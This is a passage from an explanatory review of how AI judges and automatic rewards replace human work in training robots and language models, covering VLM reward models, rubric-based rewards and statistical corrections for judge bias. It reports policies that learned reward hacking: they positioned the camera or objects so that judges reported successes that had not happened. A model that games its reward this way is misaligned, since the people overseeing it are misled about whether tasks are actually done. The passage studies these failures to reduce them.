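| Wrote and revised only the reward, as in Eureka | 2.10 |
| Wrote a reference motion that then stayed fixed | 3.60 |
| Chose its own approach | 3.61 |
| Wrote and revised both the motion and the reward (RoboForge) | 3.97 |

Most of the improvement came from having a reference motion at all. Revising the motion added less, and on one of the four robots a fixed motion scored slightly higher than a revised one. When GPT-6 Astra chose its own approach, it wrote a reference motion for 16 of the 19 tasks without being told to.

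### Which human inputs each route removes

All these routes can remove the third kind of human input, judging outputs during training. They differ in the other three:

| Route | Saying what is wanted | Supplying examples | Checking the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward code with a fitness function (Eureka) | Task description and fitness function | None | The same fitness function |
| Reward code without one (LEARN-Opt, RDA) | Task description; RDA also uses a success condition | None | Human-written metrics; for RDA, also another AI model |
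| Picture scores (CLIP) | One or two sentences | None | A person labels attempts |
| Recorded movement | Choice of movements and a tracking reward | Videos or motion capture | Tracking errors and falls |
| Movement written by a language model | Task description and tracking terms | None | People rate videos |

A fitness function still relies on human judgement, but people exercise that judgement before training. Whoever writes the function has to anticipate odd tricks, whereas the person who compared backflip clips in 2017 could reject them as they appeared. RDA recovers some of that ability by assessing what the robot does.

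Recorded movement needs the most human material, but it makes the result easier to check, because a robot that stays close to a recording of an athlete's flip has done a flip. When a language model writes the reference, the robot can follow it closely and still do something nobody would call a flip, which is why Nayak's and Li's teams both needed people to rate the videos.

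## Can a real robot learn from an automatic reward?

Reward code like Eureka's reads the position of every object from the simulator. A real robot has only its cameras and the sensors in its body, so a person or another system has to work out from the images whether, for example, the lid is on the pot. Engineers sometimes write rules for this, such as tracking coloured pixels in one part of the camera image. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona et al., 2026) describes such rules as fragile, and each new task needs its own. Several teams have therefore used a vision-language model (VLM) to score the robot from camera images. They have tested this on manipulation, such as picking up, pushing and opening things, but not on athletic movements such as flips.

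### What makes manipulation hard to score

In camera images, the robot's own arm often hides the object it is handling. Pressing a button or releasing a latch can take a fraction of a second and change only a few pixels. A nut held just above a peg looks much like a nut that has dropped onto it. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) add in their survey, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, that progress depends on what happened earlier. A half-open drawer, for example, looks the same whether the robot is opening or closing it.

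A success reward is 1 if the robot finishes the task and 0 otherwise. A progress reward also gives partial credit. If the task is to put a lid on a pot, picking up the lid might raise the progress score from 0 to 0.3, moving it over the pot might raise the score to 0.7, and dropping it might lower the score to 0.1. The success reward stays at 0 throughout. Success is easier to judge, but as in simulation, a robot early in training may never earn the reward. Progress takes finer judgement, and a robot may learn to collect partial credit without ever finishing.

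In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models to predict either progress or success from video, and compared the two as rewards in simulation. Robots learned almost as well from predicted progress as from the simulator's true reward, but much less well from predicted success. A progress score from 1 to 5 worked as well as a continuous one.

They also found a strong correlation (0.83) between a reward model's accuracy on recorded attempts and the success of the robots that learned from it. In the experiments on text, accuracy was a poor guide to how well the trained models performed. The robot result comes from three simulated tasks and from versions of one reward model at different stages of training. Accuracy probably predicts success better when the reward models differ as much as those versions did.

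### Turning successes into failures

Most videos in robot datasets are demonstrations in which a person successfully steers the robot through a task. A reward model trained only on successes can't learn what failure looks like. Lee and colleagues create examples of failure from the same videos in two ways.

The first is to keep the video and change the instruction. If the robot puts a pepper in a pot, the video scores 5 for the original instruction. For "clean the pot on the stove" it scores 1, and for an instruction to put the pepper on a shelf it earns partial credit, because the robot did at least move the pepper. The second is to keep the instruction and cut the video short. A VLM then checks each new example and rejects those whose score doesn't fit this scale:

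1. Nothing relevant to the task has changed.
2. There is a small change towards the goal, but not enough.
3. There is good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements are unmet.
4. One minor requirement is missing.
5. The final state meets every requirement.

With these examples and some real failures that people had scored, the training set came to about 45,000 videos. Without the artificial failures, the average error of the smaller RoboReward model rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points.

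On a test set of 2,831 videos with human-checked scores, the larger model had an average error of 0.67 points, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5 mini, 0.81 for GPT-5 and 0.91 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained for robotics. But errors varied widely between robots and camera angles. GPT-5's error was 0.28 on one collection of videos and 1.37 on another, so a developer would have to test a judge on the robot it will score.

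The team then used the larger model to train a real robot arm. The arm's policy had already learned from demonstrations but rarely succeeded at either of the two test tasks. In one version of the experiment, a person gave a reward of 1 or 0 at the end of each attempt. In the others, a model gave a score from 1 to 5.

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
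| Before this training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials, so one trial changes it by five percentage points. The person's lead over RoboReward on the first task is five trials and could be due to chance. RoboReward's lead over Gemini on that task, ten successes against two, is much less likely to be due to chance.

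The automatic reward saved relatively little work per task. Training ran for 6,000 steps and each attempt lasted at most 70 steps, so the person judged at least 86 attempts, each with a yes or no. The saving becomes large only when one reward model works for many tasks without further labels.

### Learning from failed attempts

Real failures are common in robotics, but they are hard to score. Software can score a successful demonstration by assuming that progress rises steadily from 0 to 1. But in a failed attempt, the robot may get most of the way, drop the object and start again, so a person would have to watch closely to score each moment.

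Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, avoid this by comparing whole attempts. Their reward model still learns progress scores from successful demonstrations. It also sees pairs of videos and learns to predict which one does the task better, with the same kind of penalty that reward models for chatbots use. Nobody has to label these pairs by hand, because the software builds them from what it already knows:

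- a success and a failure at the same task
- a video that matches the instruction and one of a different task
- a normal video and a version in which part of the action runs backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its work

The training data has more than a million videos from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people.

The team tested the model by having it rank failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. They measured its ranking with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair is in the right order and about 0 for guessing. A version that learned only progress scores reached 0.31. Adding comparisons without any real failures raised this to 0.54, and adding real failures raised it to 0.64. If there are no ties, a score of 0.31 means about 66% of pairs were in the right order, and 0.64 means about 82%.

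In a test on a real arm, Robometer raised a pretrained policy's success rate from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes. The smaller RoboReward model raised it to 55%. On a two-stage task, Robometer reached 70% and RoboReward stayed at 20%. RoboReward often gave the top score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. Robometer also determined when an attempt counted as a success, so people only had to put the objects back between attempts.

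### Learning with no other signal

Both of those trials began with policies that had learned from demonstrations and already succeeded some of the time. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test. Its robots began with random movements and received only the scores of an eight-billion-parameter VLM, with no demonstrations, success labels or other rewards.

At each step, SOLE-R1 receives the goal, the first picture, the most recent pictures and its own previous score. It writes down what has changed and whether the change helps, then gives a progress score between −100 and 100, which the software turns into a reward. The team trained it on demonstrations they had deliberately spoiled by inserting random actions in simulation and reversing short stretches of real videos. In simulation, software could also calculate the true progress from the distances between the gripper,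 the object and the goal.

The team tried 40 tasks, 34 simulated and six on a real robot. Robots trained with SOLE-R1's rewards succeeded at least half the time on 24 of them, compared with seven for GPT-5. RoboReward and Robometer had almost no success outside one group of simulated tasks, so a reward model that can improve a partly trained robot may be of little use to an untrained one. The real-robot results are less certain than the simulated ones because they come from one training run per task, rather than an average of three.

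### Perceived and true success

Schroeder and colleagues checked whether the failed robots had received high scores from their judges without completing the tasks. For each task, they compared perceived success, the highest progress the judge reported during an attempt, with true success, the highest true reward the robot received. They averaged both figures over several attempts.

If perceived and true success are both low, the judge correctly rated the robot as failing, but its rewards gave too little guidance for the robot to improve. High perceived success with low true success is reward hacking. Most of SOLE-R1's failures were of the first kind, while most of GPT-5's and the Gemini models' were reward hacking.

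The team also reviewed 100 attempts by hand and recorded the main cause of each failure:

| Main cause | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Could not tell the state of a partly hidden object | 29% | 11% | 13% |
| Gave credit because the scene looked close to the goal | 15% | 18% | 20% |
| Reported a success that had not happened | 9% | 42% | 38% |
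| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% |

When the gripper hid an object, for example, a general-purpose model might wrongly label it as lifted. Policies learned to move the camera or the objects into positions that produced such mistakes. OpenAI's robot hand had fooled people in much the same way.

SOLE-R1 resisted reward hacking partly because its training included failed attempts. When the team trained a version without the attempts containing random actions, reward hacking increased substantially. Removing the written reasoning instead made the scores flatter and noisier, so robots learned less, but they hacked the reward less often than in the version trained without failures.

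The comparison requires a measure of true success, which a simulator can supply. On a real robot, somebody has to watch.

### Why false positives do the most damage

A judge can miss a real success (a false negative) or accept a failure as a success (a false positive). False positives are especially harmful early in training, when nearly every attempt fails.

Gumbsch and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL as a judge on a simulated task in which a robot places a can. It accepted all the clips that showed a completed task and 26.1% of those that did not. If a robot succeeded in 20 of its first 1,000 attempts, a judge with these error rates would reward the 20 successes and about 256 failures, so only about 7% of the rewards would go to real successes. On another task, fitting a nut onto a peg, the judge often reported success as soon as the robot picked up the nut. A robot trained on those rewards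 earned more of them over time but never completed the task.

The team's method, Demo2Reward, rewrites the judge's instruction before training begins. It takes a few demonstrations in which a person has marked when the task is complete, and cuts them into clips that end at different moments. A second VLM sees a demonstration and some of the judge's mistakes, and proposes a new instruction. If the judge does better on the clips with the new wording, the software keeps it. This happens 100 times per run. The software scores each instruction as follows:

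score = share of incomplete clips rejected + 0.01 × share of complete clips accepted

Because the weight is small, the score depends almost entirely on avoiding false positives. An instruction that makes the judge reject everything scores 1 out of a possible 1.01, so the search can get stuck on one. The team therefore runs the search ten times and keeps the best result.

The final instructions spell out what to look for, such as whether a mug is fully under the coffee machine. Some contain errors that a person would be unlikely to write, such as calling a blue stick red, apparently because the model identifies it as red when it is beside the gripper.

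For the can, the new instruction cut false positives from 26.1% to 0%, but the judge now missed 31.2% of real successes. In the example above, it would reward about 14 attempts, all real successes. Gupta and Joshi's formula for the surviving signal gives the new judge a slightly lower value than the old one, 0.69 instead of 0.74. Robots trained with the new judge still did better, presumably because the old judge's false positives weren't random and a robot could learn to trigger them, for example by holding the can in the air.

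The 0% figure is optimistic because it comes from the same clips that the search used. Those clips were unfinished parts of successful demonstrations, so they didn't include failures such as picking up the wrong object. A trial on a real arm is better evidence. The arm learned to put a lid on a pot about as well with Demo2Reward as with a hand-defined success check. After about 100 attempts, its success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction. The team had first collected 20 demonstrations by steering the arm remotely.

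### Asking a stronger model an easier question

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, disagree with using progress scores. They argue that VLMs are better at answering questions about pictures than at giving precise grades, so their system, VLMeg, asks GPT-5.5 only whether the robot has finished.

VLMeg makes that question easier by supplying a picture of what success looks like. It adapts a video-generating model to the task with three to five videos of successful attempts. At the start of each new attempt, the model generates a video of the task going well from the robot's current position. Software then compares the robot's camera pictures with the end of this video. If none is similar enough, the attempt counts as a failure and GPT-5.5 is not called. Otherwise, GPT-5.5 receives the starting picture, the generated picture of success and the most similar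 camera picture, and outputs 1 or 0.

In a small test on closing a tap, the reference pictures raised the judge's accuracy from 42% to 100%. The choice of camera picture also affected the results. The judge recognised all real successes when the arm was close to its position in a successful demonstration, but only 20% of them when the arm was far from it.

A yes-or-no reward alone taught robots too slowly, so VLMeg adds a bonus at each step for resembling the generated video. This bonus is effectively a progress reward. With the bonus alone, a robot could score well by copying the arm's movements without moving the object. GPT-5.5's verdict detects this, and the bonus gets the robot close enough to completing the task for a verdict to be useful. Because VLMeg uses both, its disagreement with Lee's team is smaller than it first appears.

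VLMeg beat RoboReward, Robometer and other reward models on 12 simulated tasks. It also beat RoboReward, the only one it was compared with on a real robot, on three tasks that included stacking a cube and picking up an apple. But people still took control during the real training when the robot needed help, which also brought it into positions where the judge could recognise success. They stepped in less often as the robot improved. GPT-5.5 replaced the key press that a person would otherwise have used to mark each success.

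GPT-5.5 is the newest general-purpose model in any of these trials, and the results for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro probably understate what current models can do. In VLMeg's own tests, GPT-5.5 was more reliable than GPT-4.1, and both were much better judges than an open model with eight billion parameters. But a stronger model still can't see an object hidden by the gripper. Each team also compared its own system with earlier ones, and its own did better. RoboReward came first on its creators' benchmark but did poorly in the training experiments of all four later studies, at least on difficult tasks.

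### Practising in generated video

Letting the robot practise in predicted video also reduces human work, because nobody has to tidy up after it. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*, train a world model, which is a video model that predicts what the camera would show after each of the robot's actions. The policy practises inside these predictions, and a VLM judges whether the predicted video shows success.

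This adds a new source of false positives, because the predicted video may show a success that would not happen in reality. The researchers therefore run each successful sequence of actions through the world model again with different random noise. If the VLM judges the second video a failure, they discard the attempt. A real effect of the robot's actions should appear in both videos, while an invented one often won't. A mistake that the world model makes every time would still pass this check.

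On real robots, this practice raised success rates by 21.7 percentage points over policies that learned from three demonstrations per task. The world model learned from recordings of the robot handling objects without a particular task, so people didn't have to collect new practice data or reset the scene for each task.

### Robots that work for hours

The trials above mostly involve one short task at a time. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, has trained a model called π∗0.6 for longer jobs. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, report that it made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. It also assembled boxes for use in a factory. Its training combines human work with an automatic measure of progress:

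1. The policy learns from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots, then from demonstrations of the particular job.
2. The robot tries the job. Each attempt receives a label for success or failure, and an expert can take over by remote control to correct a mistake.
3. A second network, called the value function, learns from all the attempts to predict how many steps remain before the job is done.
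4. The software uses these predictions to mark actions as good or bad. The policy learns from both, with the marks attached, and when the robot goes to work the software asks it for good ones.

The mark depends on the advantage, which in simplified form is:

advantage = (steps remaining before − steps remaining after) − steps taken

Suppose the value function predicts 600 remaining steps. If the prediction falls to 500 after the robot takes 50 steps, the advantage is 100 − 50 = 50, and the robot has done better than expected. If it falls only to 580, the advantage is 20 − 50 = −30, and the robot has done worse than expected. These advantages help to find the real cause of a failure. A robot that picks up the espresso machine's filter holder at a bad angle may not struggle until it tries to insert it. A good value function predicts more remaining steps as soon as the robot grasps the holder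 badly, so the software marks the grasp as the mistake.

On some of the hardest jobs, training on the robot's own attempts more than doubled the number completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π∗0.6* (2025), reports success rates above 90%. The value function scores each moment without a person, but it learned what counts as success from labels on whole attempts, much as Christiano's reward model learned from comparisons of clips.

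### What people still do

Most of these robots start from demonstrations supplied by people. SOLE-R1's robots started without any, but their judge had learned from demonstrations of other tasks. Physical Intelligence expects demonstrations to remain the way to define new behaviours, while the robot's own experience may become the largest source of training data.

When a robot trained on demonstrations makes a small error, it ends up in a position that no demonstration covered, where it is more likely to make a larger one. An expert can correct it by taking over at that point and showing it how to recover. This works only if the expert notices the problem in time and handles it well. Physical Intelligence found corrections useful for obvious mistakes and relied on the robot's own practice for speed and consistency.

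Success labels are the easiest of these inputs to automate, and RoboReward, Robometer and VLMeg can each supply them for short tasks. It is harder to judge whether a shirt is folded well enough for a customer, or to notice a mistake early in a job that takes several minutes. Lee and colleagues leave longer tasks with several stages to future work, and Robometer may not retain information about an important event from much earlier in a long attempt.

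Someone also has to put the drawer back or unfold the shirt before the next attempt. In Robometer's trials, these resets were the only thing people had to do during training. *pi models*, a personal page of notes and therefore a weak source, lists resets, labels and corrections among the human work that π∗0.6 still needs.

Human work continues after training. In a 2026 post by Physical Intelligence, a partner describes using π0.6, the model that π∗0.6 builds on, to pack orders in customers' warehouses. When the robot gets stuck, people step in, and their interventions become training data for the next version. The system can therefore be useful before it is reliable, but the post doesn't include how often people help. With that help, a robot that needs it for 5% of orders and one that needs it for half could both deliver every order correctly. *Physical AI* (2026), a review from October,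 recommends reporting the rate of human intervention and the number of safety incidents as well as the success rate.

These rewards cover safety least. A robot that wrenches a drawer open may earn the same score as one that opens it gently. Liang and colleagues note that Robometer can't detect contact forces or an unstable grip until the effects become visible, and that it wasn't trained to recognise dangerous states. Schroeder and colleagues warn that robots can still exploit SOLE-R1's errors in unfamiliar situations, so a physical robot needs separate limits and monitoring. Liang's team suggests adding a safety score to the reward model, which would first require someone to label examples of danger.

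## What human work remains, and how little is enough?

Robots still need people to demonstrate tasks and put objects back between attempts. An AI judge for text needs neither, and it can score a million responses without a person reading any of them. People did most of the work behind it earlier, by producing the text, example answers and comparisons that language models usually learn from, as Liu and colleagues describe in their statistical survey of RLHF.

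People also tell the judge what to look for and check whether it does. This can take little work. Constitutional AI needed only 16 short principles, and a few thousand existing labels were enough to choose the judge's prompt for Reddit summaries. But broad principles leave a lot to the judge's interpretation, so some developers now use a separate rubric for each question, which takes far more writing.

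### From a rubric to a reward

The best-known such rubrics are those of HealthBench, a medical benchmark. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop its 5,000 health conversations and their rubrics. The physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria, roughly ten per conversation.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics like these for training. Each criterion has a weight, and a judge gives a verdict of 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. The reward is the share of the total weight that the response earns:

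reward = Σ (weight × verdict) / Σ weight

One of their questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg patient with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit of dose), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly can cause harm. The table shows how the rubric, with the weights from the team's experiments, applies to two invented answers. One works through the formula and recommends the full 780 mEq. The other recommends 150 mEq and explains the danger of going faster, but shows no calculation.

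| Criterion | Weight | Full dose, with working | Safe dose, no working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the right formula | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Shows the calculation, then the reduced dose | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and test results | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains what the test result means | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
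| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| **Reward** | 5.3 in total | 2.0 / 5.3 = 0.38 | 2.6 / 5.3 = 0.49 |

The safe answer scores only slightly higher. If the judge gives the first answer credit for the fourth criterion because it includes the calculation, even though it omits the reduced dose, that dangerous answer's reward rises to 0.51 and it scores higher than the safe one. GPT-4o-mini often made this kind of mistake in Mahmoud's experiments.

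A weighted sum also lets several small merits outweigh one serious fault. Gunjal and colleagues found fixed weights brittle, and got better results overall by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. The judge then decides how to weigh the criteria, so a developer can no longer see exactly why one answer scored higher than another.

Rubrics can also supplement automatic checks, which don't catch faulty reasoning behind a correct answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work that adds criteria to penalise such reasoning.

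### Who has to write the rubric?

Gunjal's team at the data company Scale AI tested whether the physicians' rubrics were necessary. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and evaluated it on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Score from 1 to 10, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Score from 1 to 10, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
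| Rubric that a model wrote from the question alone | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A model that had seen a reference answer wrote rubrics about as useful for training as the physicians' rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that expert guidance is crucial, whether it comes as a rubric or as a reference answer. Their figures make that case look weaker, because when GPT-4o wrote the rubrics without reference answers, the trained model scored 34.2%, almost the same as with the physicians' rubrics. Scale AI, where the paper was produced, also sells the kind of expert work that the paper recommends. And because GPT-4o-mini did the marking in both training and evaluation, some of the gains may come from learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly.

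*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which tested judging, gave a very different result. The researchers collected 1,147 pairs of responses and had experts write a rubric of yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing the responses. Two people wrote each rubric independently, and a senior reviewer combined their versions. Models then chose the better response in each pair with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, and with the human rubric.

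| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Guessing would score 50%. The models could mostly apply a good rubric but did not write one. In one example, a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" and gives no interest rate. The human rubric gives credit for pointing out the missing rate and asking for it. The model's rubric rewards correct arithmetic, so a response that invents a rate of 3% scores higher than one that asks. In another example, the user wants code that converts every possible database query from one language to another. The experts wanted the response to say that this is unrealistic, while the model's rubric required particular software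 libraries that nobody had mentioned.

Writing more criteria did not help. With 32 sampled rubrics instead of four, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%. The best of five automatic methods covered 54% of the experts' criteria, and more than half of the criteria from every method matched nothing in the human rubric. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% accuracy with just two human criteria per prompt, compared with 58.0% with a full rubric of its own.

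The benchmark overstates the gap for ordinary prompts, because Zhang and colleagues chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident. The models in the table are also no longer the strongest. The two studies are still compatible. On a typical medical question, a model probably knows most of what a good answer should contain. It is more likely to miss a requirement when the question is flawed and a person would notice that the sensible response is to ask a question or refuse.

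Some of the gap may close without a new human rubric for each question. *RubricRAG* (2026) looks up existing rubrics for similar questions and shows them to the model before it writes its own. Scores from these rubrics tracked scores from human-written ones more closely than those from any other method tested, including training a model to imitate human rubrics. A human-written rubric can therefore be reused for many questions, as long as they are similar to the one it was written for.

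A good rubric still needs a capable judge. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, weak judges could not distinguish expert writing from a model's, even with rubrics optimised for that purpose.

### What AI companies pay people to write

Companies are buying a lot of this work. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), an October 2026 article on the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), draws on interviews with more than 30 workers. It attributes the shift away from rating to the shortcomings of chatbots trained on people's ratings, which had learned to sound clever but were still too unreliable for much real work. Programming was the exception, because software could test the code. AI companies have since spent billions of dollars paying professionals to define good work in fields that have no such test.

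The workers in the article do several kinds of job:

- writing rubrics, or marking other people's rubrics
- writing the ideal answer to a request, sometimes with every step of the reasoning
- inventing "stumpers", which are requests that current models fail
- scoring chatbot responses against a rubric
- acting out a company for days, with emails, meeting notes and forecasts, so that others can set tasks inside it

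People still rate responses, but much of the work is now closer to setting and marking an exam. One worker, who uses the name Katya, started doing this work after AI had automated much of her field, content marketing. On her first project, she wrote requests a user might make, the ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made that answer ideal. Each task took several hours.

Mercor, which hired Katya, recruits professionals to produce training data, and its customers have included OpenAI and Anthropic. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that it pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That averages about $133 each, or three hours' work at the $45 an hour in the advertisement Katya first saw. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor wants to open an office in Asia and win more customers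 there, including Chinese AI developers.

Advertised pay varies widely. *The AI Training Rate Card*, a tracker run by the job board AITraining.jobs, found 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate on December 4, 2026. For work in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, the median advertised rate was $300 at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. Actual earnings may differ from these rates, and the roles may need very different qualifications.

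Growing demand has not made the work secure. Katya's first project stopped after two days. A later one was almost identical but paid $8 an hour less, and she now also had to write requests that the model failed to handle. Almost every Mercor worker in the article described the same pattern of more demanding work, shorter time limits and falling pay. Many unemployed graduates are competing for this work, so the pattern doesn't show that companies need less of it.

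The pressure also affects the data. One retail expert had eight hours for each stumper, then five, then three and a half. She began asking Copilot and ChatGPT how to write requests they would fail, and used another chatbot to make the results sound human. The data companies forbid this and monitor workers' computers, because they sell human expertise. The "human" data that developers use to check their judges may therefore come partly from models.

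### Correcting a judge's average

Human checking costs less if a developer needs only a few labels, and a few can be enough to correct an automated judge's average. Suppose the judge marks 10,000 responses as good (1) or bad (0), and its average is 0.70. People and the judge then both mark a random sample of 500 responses of the same kind. If the judge's average on those 500 is 0.05 higher than the people's, the corrected estimate is 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65.

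Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference:

corrected estimate = judge's average on N items − average of (judge's score − human score) on n items

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes that the estimate is right on average for samples of any size, and nobody has to work out why the judge is too generous. But the 500 items must be a random sample of the kind of response being evaluated. If people check only easy responses, the correction will be wrong for the rest.

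The correction is itself uncertain, because it comes from only 500 items. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the variance, which measures how much the estimate would change from one sample to another:

variance = Var(judge's score) / N + Var(judge's score − human score) / n

In the example, suppose the judge passes bad responses in 10% of all cases and fails good ones in 5%. The first term is 0.21 / 10,000, or 0.00002, and the second is 0.1475 / 500, or 0.00030. The square root of their sum gives a typical error of 1.8 percentage points, compared with 2.1 points from the 500 human labels alone. Without the judge, people would have to label about 720 responses to reach 1.8 points, so the judge's 10,000 verdicts save about 220 human labels.

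Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the second term, so another million verdicts from the judge would barely help. A more refined version of the method adjusts how much the estimate relies on the judge, which makes the 500 labels as useful as about 860.

### The limit on what a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues proved how far this can go. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones, the most that any unbiased method can multiply the value of the human labels by is:

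1 / (1 − ρ²)

This holds for yes-or-no scores and random samples, however many verdicts the judge gives. In the example, ρ² is 0.44 and the limit is 1.79, so 500 human labels plus the judge's verdicts are equivalent to at most about 890 human labels alone.

The paper's main result concerns the newest models. If the judge agrees with the true scores no more often than the model being tested succeeds, ρ² cannot exceed 0.5. The limit is then 2, so the judge can at best halve the number of human labels.

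Suppose a strong model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and the judge grades 900 of those 1,000 answers correctly. The judge misses 50 of the model's 100 mistakes and wrongly rejects 50 good answers, so half of the 100 answers it rejects are good. Because the judge makes as many errors as the model, its verdicts provide little information. Here ρ² is only 0.20, and a developer who would otherwise need 1,000 human labels still needs about 800.

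High agreement doesn't remove the problem, because a better model also makes fewer mistakes to find. It can also mislead a developer who uses the judge to rank models. In the worst case, a judge that agrees with people 95% of the time could overrate one model by five points and underrate another by five. Without a correction, it can therefore reliably rank only models more than ten points apart, while competing models often differ by one or two points.

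In tests on two benchmarks, savings stayed below the limit of 2 except when leading models of 2024 judged Llama-2-7B, a much weaker model. These models are old, but the proof of the limit doesn't depend on them.

The proof also shows when a judge can save much more. If it makes only a quarter as many mistakes as the model it is marking, the limit rises from 2 to 8. This can happen when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when a developer has enough data to train a specialised judge. Long summaries may be such a case, but research proposals are not yet.

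All of this assumes the human labels are correct. When experts disagree as much as they first did on research proposals, the correction moves the judge towards an unreliable target. In that case, it may be better to pay for fewer labels and give people time to discuss them.

### Where to spend the labels

A developer can also choose which items people see. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes that the judge rate everything and people rate a sample, with more human ratings for the types of item where the judge predicts people's opinions poorly. If the judge is reliable on spelling but not on humour, people should spend most of their time rating jokes. The estimate must correct for the uneven sampling, which the developer can do because they know how likely each item was to be chosen. The same calculation shows in advance how many human ratings a study needs.

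More complicated designs aren't always worth their cost. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends starting with a simple human sample organised by the judge's scores, for example by drawing some items from each range. Further corrections should be added only if they improve the result enough to justify their full cost.

Correcting a particular bias without human labels can do harm. Judges often favour long responses, but *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that longer summaries tended to be better (a correlation of 0.79) on SummEval, a collection of machine summaries with human scores. Correcting for length there made the judge worse at finding the best summaries. You can't tell from the judge's scores alone whether length is a bias or a sign of quality, so somebody has to look at some summaries.

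The way people check AI judgements also matters. For *R2-Write* (2026), which trains models to write stories and reports, three experts reviewed AI judges' scores and reasons for 100 cases and agreed with them 90.3% of the time on average. This takes little human work, but the experts saw the verdict before giving their own opinion. People rarely noticed a switched choice in Wu's experiment, so agreement with a judge's finished explanation is weak evidence. Having the experts score the responses first would be a stricter test.

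### Training on a few human labels and many AI labels

Pooling human and judge labels in one dataset barely reduces the judge's bias when the human labels are few. For example, 500 human labels added to 10,000 from a judge make up less than 5% of the data. *ABC-Align* (2026) describes this pooling as a natural approach that developers use in practice.

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, instead apply the same kind of correction to DPO, the training method that needs no separate reward model. They ask the judge to label the pairs that people have already labelled. Training then minimises:

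penalty on AI labels − (penalty on the shared pairs with AI labels − penalty on the same pairs with human labels)

If the judge favours long responses more than people do, the difference in brackets estimates how much this bias pushes the policy towards longer responses, and subtracting the difference removes that push.

The human-labelled pairs often come from a different model, so the method gives more weight to pairs that resemble the new data. If the current model is three times as likely as the old one to write each response in a pair, that pair counts nine times. Xia and colleagues tested the method on film-review sentiment, summaries and dialogue, and report that it did better than simple mixing and came close to training on clean labels throughout. In some of these tests another model stood in for people, so the evidence about real human preferences is limited.

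The method will struggle if the policy learns a trick that appears in none of the human-labelled pairs, because no weight can make up for the missing example. A developer would therefore still need some new labels as training goes on.

Learning more from each label also reduces the number needed. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses the time a person takes to choose to estimate how strong their preference is, which an ordinary comparison doesn't record. Quicker choices suggest stronger preferences. Some people are faster than others, so the method compares times only within a group, such as one person's answers. In tests with artificial data, it matched standard reward model training with 61% to 83% of the labels. The response times were simulated, and real ones would also reflect interruptions and long texts.

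### Is human work disappearing or moving?

The argument that human work is disappearing rests on how little of it each judgement now needs. Gunjal's medical training set has about 20,000 questions with an average of 7.5 criteria each. With 16 responses per question, one pass through the data requires about 2.4 million verdicts. People gave none of these verdicts, and a model also wrote the criteria. Rubrics are also reusable, so the physicians' work on HealthBench can help test later medical models.

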